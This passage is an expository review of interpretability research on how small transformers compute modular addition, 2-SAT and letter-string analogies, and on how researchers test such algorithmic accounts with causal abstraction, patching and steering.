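*The Clock and the Pizza* calls Nanda and colleagues' procedure the "clock" and compares two transformers that add modulo 59. One has ordinary attention. The other has constant attention weights, so its attention can add the two embeddings but can't do the multiplication that the clock requires. Both networks arrange the numbers in circles.

The network with constant attention appears to use a different procedure, the "pizza". It averages the two points on the circle, which gives a midpoint somewhere inside. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. The two procedures assign these scores to a candidate c:

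$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. A pizza network should therefore do poorly on such pairs, unlike a clock network.

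The full networks use several circles, which masks this weakness because numbers opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When the researchers kept just one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it was 91.4%. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference, and with three circles it was 100%.

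For the constant-attention network reduced to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores. The clock formula explained 75%, so the wrong algorithm can fit fairly well. The errors distinguished the two algorithms more clearly.

### One description for many networks

The researchers also trained networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the pizza and clock algorithms. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings.

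The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that these networks have more in common than this suggests. It compares them to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that the remainders of a whole number below 91 after division by 7 and 13 determine the number. For example, only 10 has remainders of 3 and 10. Similarly, each frequency in the networks narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every group.

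The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network learns should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. In clock networks, pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks, the number closely fitted a logarithmic curve over a wide range of moduli. This is good evidence for the description the three types share, but that description doesn't specify how neurons pick out each group of numbers. It also wouldn't have been enough on its own to predict which pairs a pizza network gets wrong.

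In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the clock account. They recorded which pair of numbers, a and b, activated each neuron most in 703 trained networks. The two numbers were usually close together in transformers with either constant or ordinary attention, as expected in a pizza network. They also ran principal component analysis on a clock network published in the earlier study, and its neurons' inputs formed the same filled disc as in a pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

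If they are right, the step in Nanda and colleagues' account where the network combines the two angles needs revision. The evidence that the network later represents the summed angle and reads the answer from it still stands. The two kinds of network also still differ in their errors, and any account in which they share an algorithm would have to explain why.

How similar two networks look depends a lot on what researchers compare. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for the smallest set of directions in a layer that is enough to perform a task and whose removal reduces performance to chance.

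Schiffman first trained three small transformers from different seeds to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common. A three-dimensional subspace of each network's 64-dimensional activations was enough for the task, but the three subspaces were nearly at right angles to one another. After a change of coordinates, the activations within them had correlations near 0.99, which showed that they carried almost the same information. Comparing individual weights or neurons would have missed this similarity.

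In transformers trained to add modulo 53, Schiffman fitted a linear operation to what happens in this small space when one input increases by 1. At the moment of grokking, the operation became a set of rotations. This supports the circular account because the method didn't assume rotations. The number and choice of frequencies varied across seeds.

Schiffman also derived a formula for the delay τ between memorisation and generalisation with modulus p:

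$$\tau=-\Omega\log\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{crit}}}{p}\right)$$

Here Ω is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, and p_crit is the modulus below which grokking shouldn't happen. The reasoning is that a larger modulus offers more usable frequencies, and weight decay spreads the computation over all of them. In experiments, the delay fell roughly in inverse proportion to weight decay. It also fell as p increased, as the formula predicts, and networks with p = 11, 13 or 17 hadn't grokked after 50,000 steps. Schiffman estimated Ω and p_crit from the same runs, so the theory predicted the shape of the delay curve but not the lengths of the delays.

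Other descriptions of the same task are still in use. For instance, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes what two-layer networks learn as majority voting among waves.

A network can use a simple algorithm even when the first analysis of it looks complicated, as happened with modular multiplication. Networks that had learned it seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of frequencies, which suited addition but not multiplication. Multiplication becomes addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. After the researchers reordered the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies mattered, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents on a circle, as networks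 trained on addition do with the numbers themselves.

### Causal abstraction

All these studies compare an algorithm with a network, but they do so in different ways. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for the comparison. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the definitions. The algorithm A is a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A map τ translates the states of the network N into values of these variables. A is an abstraction of N under τ if

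- τ is surjective, meaning that every state of the algorithm corresponds to at least one state of the network, and
- the interventions allowed on A are exactly those that τ yields from interventions on N, so that setting a variable in the algorithm corresponds to setting some part of the network.

Researchers usually test a weaker version that uses only values arising from real inputs. They patch the algorithm and the network in parallel: in the run on a base input x, one variable v and the matching activation h take the values they had on a source input x′. The outputs should agree:

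$$f_A\big(x;\,v\leftarrow v(x')\big)=f_N\big(x;\,h\leftarrow h(x')\big)$$

The share of tests in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose a network receives four items and must answer yes if "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false, and no otherwise. For AABB, both are true, so the answer is yes. A candidate algorithm makes the two comparisons separately and then checks whether their results match. For ABCC, the first comparison is false. If researchers put that value into the algorithm's run on AABB, its answer changes to no. If the network uses this algorithm, copying the activation that represents the first comparison from its run on ABCC into its run on AABB should also change its answer to no.

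The network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and swap values in those coordinates. One widely used method, distributed alignment search, allows only linear maps that preserve lengths and angles.

### Checking every step: the 2-SAT study

A successful test of one variable doesn't show that the rest of the algorithm is right. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose axioms that cover all the algorithm's steps. In a 2-SAT problem, each clause joins two conditions with "or", such as "x is true or y is false", and the solver must decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

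Their two-layer transformer judged whether formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables could be satisfied, and was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to their analysis, the first layer parses the formula, storing each clause at the position of its second condition, and the second layer evaluates the formula under different assignments, of which there are at most 32. They could interpret the first layer from its attention patterns alone, but these were not enough for the second layer, so they used automatically learned decision trees.

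To state the axioms, divide the network into components t₁, t₂ and so on, and the algorithm into matching steps h₁, h₂ and so on. Write t≤ᵢ for everything in the network up to component i and t>ᵢ for everything after it, and likewise for h. The function αᵢ translates activations after component i into the algorithm's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. For inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution, each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε at every i:

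1. Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(t≤ᵢ(x)) = h≤ᵢ(α₀(x)). The algorithm, run from the start, has the same intermediate values as the network.
2. Component equivalence: αᵢ(t≤ᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t≤ᵢ₋₁(x))). Each step is right when it starts from the network's own values.
3. Prefix replaceability: t(x) = t>ᵢ(γᵢ(h≤ᵢ(α₀(x)))). The algorithm can replace the whole first part of the network without changing the output.
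4. Component replaceability: t(x) = t>ᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t≤ᵢ₋₁(x))))). A single step of the algorithm can replace the matching component.

Axioms 1 and 3 matter because errors can build up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 10%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the evidence from Nanda and colleagues resembles what Axioms 2 and 4 require, but not what Axioms 1 and 3 require. Nanda and colleagues checked the parts of their account one at a time, without running the whole algorithm alongside the network.

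The axioms also let researchers test statistically whether a network matches the algorithm. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from the share of test formulas on which an equation fails, and calculate a confidence interval. If an equation held on all of 1,000 random formulas, for example, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 0 to about 0.37%. The interval only applies to formulas like those in the sample, so a network could pass the test and still depart from the algorithm on a rare kind of formula.

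A proof could also cover the rare cases. For addition modulo 113, running the network on all 12,769 pairs proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. When there are too many inputs to check, a proof has to use the structure of the weights, which a correct account of the algorithm can identify.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves a bound of this kind, though for an idealised network. The network has modulus n and m randomly chosen frequencies, and its score for a candidate is a sum of m cosines, so the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm if

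$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For n = 113, six frequencies are enough to give the right answer a lead of more than 10% of its score with 90% probability. Nanda and colleagues' trained network used five. The bound explains why so few frequencies can be enough, but it doesn't guarantee that any trained network is accurate, because a trained network's neurons only approximate the cosines in the theorem.

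### Casper's challenge

Nanda and colleagues chose a task with a neat mathematical solution. In 2023, Stephen Casper set a challenge in which the analysts couldn't choose the problem. Casper published a one-layer transformer that takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. The aim was to find the hidden rule behind the training labels and the mechanism the network uses. The network labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

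The two researchers who first solved it argued that the network had memorized shapes rather than learned a formula. When the pairs are arranged in a grid, the labels form regions with straight and curved edges, and these were the shapes they thought it had memorized. Even with the attention patterns fixed at their averages, the network labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly. Two directions in the residual stream each acted as a filter on the grid, and the network output 1 where both filters were above a threshold.

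The paper tested this account with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that the account treats as interchangeable. Performance stayed at about 94%. The paper concluded that nobody could read the hidden rule from the weights, because the network hadn't learned it.

Another researcher later gave a different account of the same network. Every row of the grid has one of six patterns, such as all 1s, or 0s followed by 1s. The researcher found neurons that seem to build these patterns from simple pieces, for instance by marking the right-hand part of certain rows as 0. Four of the 1,024 neurons, added together, reproduced 98.7% of the network's outputs. Attention also seemed to matter more than in the first account. With all eight heads fixed at their averages, the network gave its usual answer for about 93% of pairs, and letting two of them vary raised this to 98.9%.

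The accounts may be partly compatible, since the network could have a general method for building rows and still store roughly where each row changes from 0 to 1. The second researcher set the weights of a similar transformer by hand to reproduce the hidden rule. This shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that the trained network uses it. A better test would check a prediction on which the accounts differ. For example, the second researcher suspected that longer training would turn the jagged patterns in the embeddings into smooth curves that fit the boundaries, but did not test this.

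### Several explanations for one network

Disagreements like this may be hard to avoid. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every possible circuit. One network used two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found a total of 159 ways to place them in the network that passed the interchange tests perfectly, with both algorithms represented.

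As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow these to one.

XOR may allow many explanations because it has only four input combinations, and many procedures can agree on all four. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, though only up to about four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so realistic data doesn't seem to remove the problem.

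Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for some purposes, but it can't settle whether a network memorised the answers or learned a procedure. To answer that question, researchers need explanations that differ in ways they can test. Schiffman looks for what equivalent explanations have in common, such as the rotations in modular addition, and makes claims only about that.

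### When interventions mislead

Like steering, patching can produce an effect through a route that the network doesn't normally use. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and others raised this objection in 2023 and called such routes dormant pathways. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates. The first depends on the rule in the prompt but has no effect on later layers. Changing the second would affect later layers, but it's 0 on every normal prompt. Two prompts with different rules then give the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

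Now a researcher patches the first run with the second along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The difference between the activations is (−2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (−1, −1), so the patched activation is (0, −1), and its second coordinate is no longer 0. The output may change exactly as the researcher predicted, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to represent the rule.

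Wu and others replied in 2024 that explanations found by distributed alignment search still allow people to predict and manipulate a model's behaviour. That defends their usefulness, but it doesn't show that the network works the same way on ordinary prompts. In the example, patching each coordinate separately would expose the problem. Neither patch would have any effect, because later layers ignore the first coordinate and the second is 0 in both runs.

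Sutter and colleagues raise a more general objection about the alignment map. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange tests on every network that solves it. The assumptions include that each layer preserves all information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. In that case, the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

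Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They tested language models of several sizes on choosing the right name in sentences like the Mary-and-John example. With a flexible map, the proposed algorithm matched randomly initialised models perfectly, although these had learned nothing. It also matched small trained models that couldn't do the task.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. In experiments on a 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But a linear map, like a linear probe, can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, so researchers who use only linear maps could miss a real algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn the map it describes from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs, but in their experiments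 the maps did work on inputs held out from training. A more direct safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the copy equally well, the match isn't evidence that training produced the algorithm.

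## What algorithm does a small transformer use on letter-string analogies?

Each letter-string analogy has its own rule, which a network has to infer from the worked example, whereas the rule in modular addition never changes, so a network can store it in its weights. In *Transformer See, Transformer Do*, Hellwig, Zuidema and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on letter-string analogies and then looked for the learned procedure. They propose an algorithm that links the letters of the query to those of the worked example, identifies what changed in the example, and makes the same change to the query. They describe this algorithm as an approximation of what the network computes.

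### Training on a stream of small problems

The training method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), comes from Lake and Baroni (2023). In MLC, the rule changes from one problem to the next. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes how the method joins the worked examples and the query into one string. One training item might be "abc → abd, ijk → ?", with the answer ijl, and the next "bcd → acd, pqr → ?", with the answer oqr.

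Training adjusts the weights θ to make the right answers more probable. If q is the query, (s₁, t₁) to (s_k, t_k) are the worked examples, and y_j is the j-th letter of the right answer, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{\text{problems}}\;\sum_{j}\log p_\theta\big(y_j \mid y_{<j},\,q,\,(s_1,t_1),\dots,(s_k,t_k)\big)$$

No single rule fits all the problems, so a network can only get this loss close to zero by using the examples.

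This can take a lot of training. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) re-implements MLC on a different task, an artificial grammar, and trains its transformer for 200,000 steps (50 epochs of 4,000). In that study, the transformer receives the query joined to all the examples, while the query encoder of an older type of network receives only the query by default. Joining them matters for analogies because it lets attention compare the query's letters directly with those of the example.

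*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* objects to calling MLC "meta-learning". Meta-learning methods usually train a network on a task and also train how it learns new tasks, over many cycles. MLC has only one cycle, and the network then faces new problems with no further training, so the paper considers MLC closer to pretraining. The lack of further training makes the network easier to reverse-engineer. Its weights are the same for every test problem, so anything it has worked out about a particular problem's rule must be in its activations, where researchers can patch it.

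### The experiment

Hellwig and colleagues' main network is a three-layer encoder-decoder. Its encoder lets the vector at b in "bcd → acd" include information about the a that replaces b later in the string.

According to a summary of the same title by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, the training sets in *Transformer See, Transformer Do* varied in whether problems had one worked example or several, how many permuted alphabets were used, and whether there were copy tasks, in which the query is identical to the worked example.

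In a permuted alphabet that begins m, q, d, x, a, t, the answer to "mqd → mqx, qdx → ?" is qda, because the rule replaces the last letter with the next one in that alphabet. A network that had stored the usual order would answer qdy. If the permuted alphabet never occurred in training, the network can't have its order in the weights, so it has to find the order in the input.

The tests covered transformations from the training set, compositions of these, and entirely new transformations. Suppose a network has learned to move the last letter forward one place in the alphabet and to move the first letter back one place. Then "bcd → ace" is a composition because it does both, while reversing the string would be new.

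Training also determines whether ijl or a literal answer such as ijd counts as correct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Webb, Holyoak and Lu relied on their own intuitions about which answer was the abstract one when they tested GPT-3 on letter-string problems. MLC training supplies the intended answer to every training problem, so a network that favors ijl over ijd has learned to do so from those answers. The study can therefore show how a network carries out the intended reading, but not how a solver comes to prefer it.

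### What the network could solve

When its training data included copy tasks, the network reliably solved transformations it had trained on in alphabets it had seen. It did much worse without them, and Hellwig and colleagues even say that copy tasks are what makes letter-string analogies learnable.

Performance on new alphabets improved as the training data became more varied, and the best network had trained on 200 alphabets. The number may matter because, with so many alphabets, a letter alone gives almost no information about its successor. If each alphabet is a random order of 26 letters, any given letter has a successor in about 192 of the 200, and each of the other 25 letters is that successor about eight times. With only five alphabets, a network could store all five orders and recognise which one a problem uses. It might even store all 200, or 5,000 pairs of neighbouring letters,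 but that wouldn't help with an alphabet outside the set. Success on new alphabets is therefore good evidence against a memorised table of successors.

On these problems, the network outperformed most of the frontier language models it was compared with. The comparison was uneven because the small network had trained only on this kind of problem, but it shows that the task doesn't require a large model.

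Generalisation to new transformations was much weaker. The network managed some compositions of trained transformations but failed on completely novel ones.

OwnYourAI also lists a decline in performance as the number of worked examples grows. This is odd if the network infers a rule from evidence, because a second example of the same change should make the rule clearer. Attention alone should not cause the decline either, because if a head splits its attention equally between two examples that both show "one step back", the average is still "one step back". The decline may come from difficulty finding the right letters in a longer input, or from how often the training data included several examples.

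### Why copying helps

An example of a copy task is "abc → abd, abc → ?", with the answer abd, which an induction head can produce by plain copying. Training on copy tasks doesn't make the network rely on copying, because the training data also includes ordinary problems, where copying gives the wrong answer.

According to OwnYourAI's summary, copy tasks help because they promote "matching heads", attention heads that link letters in the query to the corresponding letters in the worked example. They resemble induction heads, but an induction head depends on an earlier occurrence of the same token. To solve an ordinary analogy, a head has to link i to a because both come first in their strings, even though the letters differ.

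Copy tasks probably produce such heads because they reward matching by itself. In an ordinary problem, the network must match the letters, work out the change and apply it to get the changed letter right. Early in training it can do none of these, and getting slightly better at one hardly improves its prediction of that letter. In a copy task, the network only has to find the query's letter in the example and output the letter in the same position after the arrow.

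In a copy task, corresponding letters are identical, so a head can find them by identity or by position. A head could therefore start by matching identical letters and later switch to matching positions. Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar change in language models, where many function-vector heads started out as induction heads.

Comparing training with and without copy tasks gives good evidence that these tasks improve performance, but weaker evidence that the matching heads are the reason. Copy tasks could also help in other ways, for instance by teaching the decoder early on to produce a string of the right length. A direct test would be to train a network without copy tasks while forcing some of its heads to attend to corresponding letters. If copy tasks help by teaching the network to match letters, this network should learn about as well as one trained with them.

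### The four steps on one problem

Hellwig and colleagues worked out the algorithm for predecessor tasks. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses a typical one, "bcd → acd", in which the first letter moves back by one. With the query jkl, the answer is ikl, and the four steps go as follows:

1. *Initialization.* The network gives each letter a role. The letter b is first in the example's input, a is first in its output, and j is first in the query.
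2. *Matching.* It links the letters whose roles correspond. So j goes with b and a, k goes with the two c's, and l goes with the two d's.
3. *Computing the transformation.* It compares the linked letters within the example. From b to a is one step back, while c and d stay as they are.
4. *Applying the transformation.* It makes the same changes to the query. The j becomes i, and k and l stay the same.

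The algorithm doesn't use the identity of the letters until step 3. In the permuted alphabet that begins m, q, d, x, a, t, the corresponding problem is "qdx → mdx, xat → ?". The roles and links are the same as before. The letter m is one step back from q, and d is one step back from x, so the answer is dat. This would explain how a network can transfer to a new alphabet, provided it can look up which letters are neighbours there.

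The steps can also be put into a formula. Write pos(x) for the place of letter x in the current alphabet, and let s_i, t_i, q_i and y_i be the i-th letters of the example's input, the example's output, the query and the answer. Then

$$\text{pos}(y_i)=\text{pos}(q_i)+\big[\text{pos}(t_i)-\text{pos}(s_i)\big]$$

For the first letter of the problem above, this gives 10 + (1 − 2) = 9, which is i. The formula is more specific than the four steps because it treats the transformation as a number that could take any value. A network could also follow the steps using a short list of labels, such as "predecessor", "successor" and "unchanged", and it would give the same answers to predecessor problems.

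An encoder could carry out this formula with two layers of attention. In one layer, a head at b attends to a, and the feed-forward layer computes the difference from b to a, which is one step back. In the next layer, a matching head at j attends to b and copies this difference, and the feed-forward layer uses it to turn j into i. A three-layer network has enough layers for this, though reading the order of a new alphabet from the input takes further computation. This sketch shows only that the architecture can run the algorithm. Patching can test where a trained network does each step.

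A network could also get i by measuring the distance from b to j, which is eight letters, and moving a forward by eight. This method gives the same answer as measuring the change from b to a and applying it to j, on every problem where both are defined. It suits copy tasks well because the distance from the example to the query is zero, so the network only has to output the example's answer.

Patching can distinguish the two. A second prompt, "fgh → egh, jkl → ?", also has the answer ikl. The change from f to e is still one step back, but the distance from f to j is four. If the network follows the four steps, moving the stored quantity from this prompt into the run on "bcd → acd, jkl → ?" should not change the answer. If it uses distances, it should count four letters forward from a and answer ekl.

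### Patching and steering the attention

OwnYourAI's summary reports that visualisations of the attention patterns provided evidence for the algorithm, and that patching those patterns supported the role of specific heads in its steps. Hellwig and colleagues also report that they could steer the network "precisely according to expectations derived from the algorithm".

Patching an attention pattern differs from patching a head's whole output. At position i, a head produces a weighted average of the value vectors v_j from the other positions, with attention weights A_ij. The patch replaces the weights with a set A′ from another run and leaves the values alone:

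$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j A'_{ij}\,v_j$$

This changes where the head takes information from but not what information is there, so it suits testing the proposed matching step, which concerns where heads attend.

If the model uses this algorithm, swapping a matching head's attention patterns between two problems with the same layout should have no effect, because matching depends on roles and not on letters. Redirecting the head should change the answer in a specific way. In "bcd → acd, jkl → ?", suppose we patch the head so that the position of j fetches its change from the third pair (d and d) and the position of l fetches its change from the first pair (b and a). Then j should stay the same and l should move back to k, which gives jkk.

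An outcome like jkk would be strong evidence. It is the wrong answer to the problem, so the network's usual tendency to answer correctly can't explain it. There are 17,576 three-letter strings, so a network that the patch had merely disrupted would be unlikely to produce this one. The result would also show that the head fetched a change rather than a finished letter, because the final k comes from applying "one step back" to l, whereas the finished letter for the first place would have been i.

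Steering is stronger evidence for the proposed algorithm than matching the network's answers on ordinary problems. Any correct procedure would give those same answers, but a prediction about altered attention is less likely to succeed by accident. However, steering can work through a route the network never uses on its own. This is less of a concern with redirected attention than with an added vector, because the network itself produced the values that the head passes on. It is still a concern because l may never receive the first letter's change on a normal predecessor problem.

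Redirecting attention is the most direct test of matching. It doesn't show whether the network stores the transformation as a number or a label, because "one step back" and "predecessor" would both turn l into k.

### How much of the network the algorithm explains

The meaning of "approximates" depends on how much of the network's output the algorithm accounts for, and on which problems. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found a formula that explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the formula left out was slightly harmful noise. In the tree-search network of Brinkmann and colleagues, however, the first version of the algorithm left out partial paths that the network stored elsewhere and needed for long routes.

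The network's errors are the obvious place to look for the algorithm it uses on letter strings. The four steps, carried out exactly, solve every predecessor problem in any alphabet whose order the network can read, so a network that sometimes fails in new alphabets must do something the steps don't describe. It may match the wrong letters, misread the order, or use neighbours learned in training, and these failures would produce different wrong answers. For example, in the alphabet that begins m, q, d, x, a, t, the right answer to "qdx → mdx, xat → ?" is dat, but a network that used the usual order would answer wat.

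The restriction to predecessor tasks also matters. The same steps could plausibly handle replacing the last letter with its successor, since only step 3 would change, but they fit other letter-string problems less easily. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives the example "abbcd → abcd", which removes a repeated letter. Matching by place pairs the third letter of the input, b, with the third letter of the output, c, and leaves the fifth letter without a partner. A network that solves this problem needs another way to match letters, or another procedure.

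Results from language models are another reason to be cautious about applying findings from one task to another. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tested two models on 500 prompts for each rule and number of examples. With two examples, both largely solved the successor rule but did worse on the predecessor rule. The difficulty was in the letter that changes. On predecessor problems with two examples, the Gemma model got the first letter, which changes, right only 23.6% of the time, but got the unchanged third letter right 100% of the time. Copying a letter and changing one seem to be separate abilities in that model, as they are in the four steps. Success at one kind of change also doesn't guarantee success at another.

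The failure on completely new transformations sets the clearest limit on the claim. If the network computed the change as a number, as in the formula, it should also handle changes of a size absent from its training. Given "def → bef, jkl → ?", it would move the first letter back two steps and answer hkl, even if all its training problems had moved letters by one. Failure on a problem like this would mean that step 3 selects from changes learned in training. Failure to reverse a string would be much weaker evidence about step 3, because a reversal can't be described as a fixed step for each letter.

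Compositions, such as "bcd → ace, jkl → ?", are an intermediate case. The formula can solve them without any additions because it treats each letter separately. Here it moves j back one step, leaves k unchanged, and moves l forward one step, giving ikm. A network that followed the formula exactly would solve all compositions of this kind. A network that had learned a single label for each whole transformation would have no label for the combination and would probably make only one of the two changes. Hellwig and colleagues found that their network succeeded only partly, which fits neither account perfectly. Their network does generalize well when applying a familiar change to unfamiliar letters, in an order it has not seen before.

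## Do other transformers trained in the same way learn similar procedures?

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested MLC on a task in which made-up words stand for colours or for ways of arranging them. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. The word "fep" makes the colour before it appear three times, so "dax fep" gives red red red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" gives blue red. Each episode is a set of worked examples and queries that share the same word meanings, and the meanings change between episodes. The solver has to infer them from 14 worked examples.

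On ten new phrases, 25 people gave the right answer 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of ten trained networks got every phrase right when it gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% right when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers by probability. Networks with the same architecture trained only on the 14 worked examples got none right.

Lake and Baroni concluded that MLC produces human-like systematic generalization, meaning that the network combines familiar parts in new ways about as well as people do. The network also made some typical human mistakes, such as translating every word into exactly one colour, but Lake and Baroni had used such mistakes to generate the target answers for a fifth of the training queries. They say MLC works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query differs from the worked examples within the episode, but they don't expect it to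 work on new kinds of episodes.

### A circuit that remaps positions

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* objects that these results describe the network's behaviour without explaining what makes it systematic. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) explain part of this in *Circuit explained*. They trained a smaller network, with two encoder layers and two decoder layers, on 10,000 episodes of a simpler version of the task, in which each query applies one function to one or two symbols. The network answered 94% of 2,000 held-out queries correctly.

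Suppose that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that the prompt gives "B S D = pink blue pink" as a worked example. The function S puts the colour of its first argument between two copies of the second. If the query is "A S B", the answer is therefore "blue red blue". B moves from first place in the example to third place in the query. According to Tang and colleagues, the network solves the problem in three steps, counting S as the second position:

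1. *Unbind.* The network turns the example's output into a list of positions. Pink belongs to D, which is third in "B S D", and blue belongs to B, which is first. So "pink blue pink" becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. *Rebind.* It attaches these positions to the symbols in the query. A is first and B is third, so position 1 now stands for red and position 3 for blue.
3. *Produce.* It goes through the list 3, 1, 3 and outputs the colour for each position, which gives blue, red, blue.

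In an earlier version of the study, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), they wrote the procedure as a short program. It also fits into a formula. Write s_i and q_i for the i-th symbols of the example and the query, c_j for the j-th colour of the example's output, and y_j for the j-th colour of the answer. Then

$$y_j=\text{colour}\big(q_{\sigma(j)}\big),\quad\text{where }\sigma(j)\text{ is the position with }\text{colour}\big(s_{\sigma(j)}\big)=c_j$$

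The steps in the formula work for S and for any other function that reorders or repeats its arguments, provided the prompt contains an example of that function.

Different attention heads do different parts of this. In the encoder, each colour in "pink blue pink" attends to its symbol in "B S D" through one head and to S through another, so it receives two positions. Tang and colleagues think the network compares these positions to determine whether the symbol comes before or after S. The B in "B = blue" attends to the B in the query and receives its position, which a head in the next layer passes to "blue". In the decoder, one head attends to the next colour in the example's output and retrieves its position label, such as 3. An output head then attends to the colour whose symbol has that position in the query and copies that colour into the answer.

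### Testing the circuit

Tang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. For the first three colours of an answer, the output head attended most strongly, in over 90% of cases, to the colour that the network produced next. They then ablated the two heads that link "pink" to D and to S. Without either one, the example's position labels no longer formed clear clusters in later activations. When they kept only these two and ablated every other encoder head, the labels still formed clear clusters.

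They also tried to redirect the output. In a query such as "A S B", they swapped the positions of A and B in the head that picks them up, and froze the part of the circuit that reads the example. If the account is right, the network should then treat the query as "B S A" and favour "red blue red". The output head's attention shifted to the colours expected after the swap, and their scores rose while the scores of the original colours fell. Shuffling the positions at random didn't have this effect. But accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, so the network still gave the original answer to most queries.

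Tang and colleagues attribute this to other heads that perform the same functions. Removing any single head made little difference to accuracy, which fits that explanation. The circuit is therefore one of several overlapping routes to the answer, and the intervention is better evidence for the account of that route than for any claim to control the whole network.

They also trained linear probes to identify each prompt's function from the activations, but the probes did no better than chance. They would have succeeded if the network used function vectors, which seem to matter in language models. This network may not need function vectors because it can read the function's pattern from the example one colour at a time. However, the linear probes may have missed the information.

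All this evidence comes from two networks. The second had three encoder and three decoder layers with four heads each, and was trained on functions with up to five arguments and answers of up to 16 colours. It reached 96.0% accuracy. Tang and colleagues found the same kinds of head in it, except that one head did two of the jobs. In both networks they analysed only the attention heads, because feed-forward layers had proved less important in earlier work on similar tasks.

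The procedure resembles the one that Hellwig and colleagues propose for letter strings, since both link items by position regardless of what the items are. But a predecessor problem replaces one letter without moving any, whereas the task here rearranges symbols that keep their colours. Position remapping handles a reversal easily because σ lists the positions backwards. It can't turn j into i, because it only outputs colours that the prompt already pairs with the query's symbols. Tang and colleagues note that when an answer isn't in the input, transformers typically rely on fixed transformations, often in their feed-forward layers.

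### Rules that the networks fail to apply

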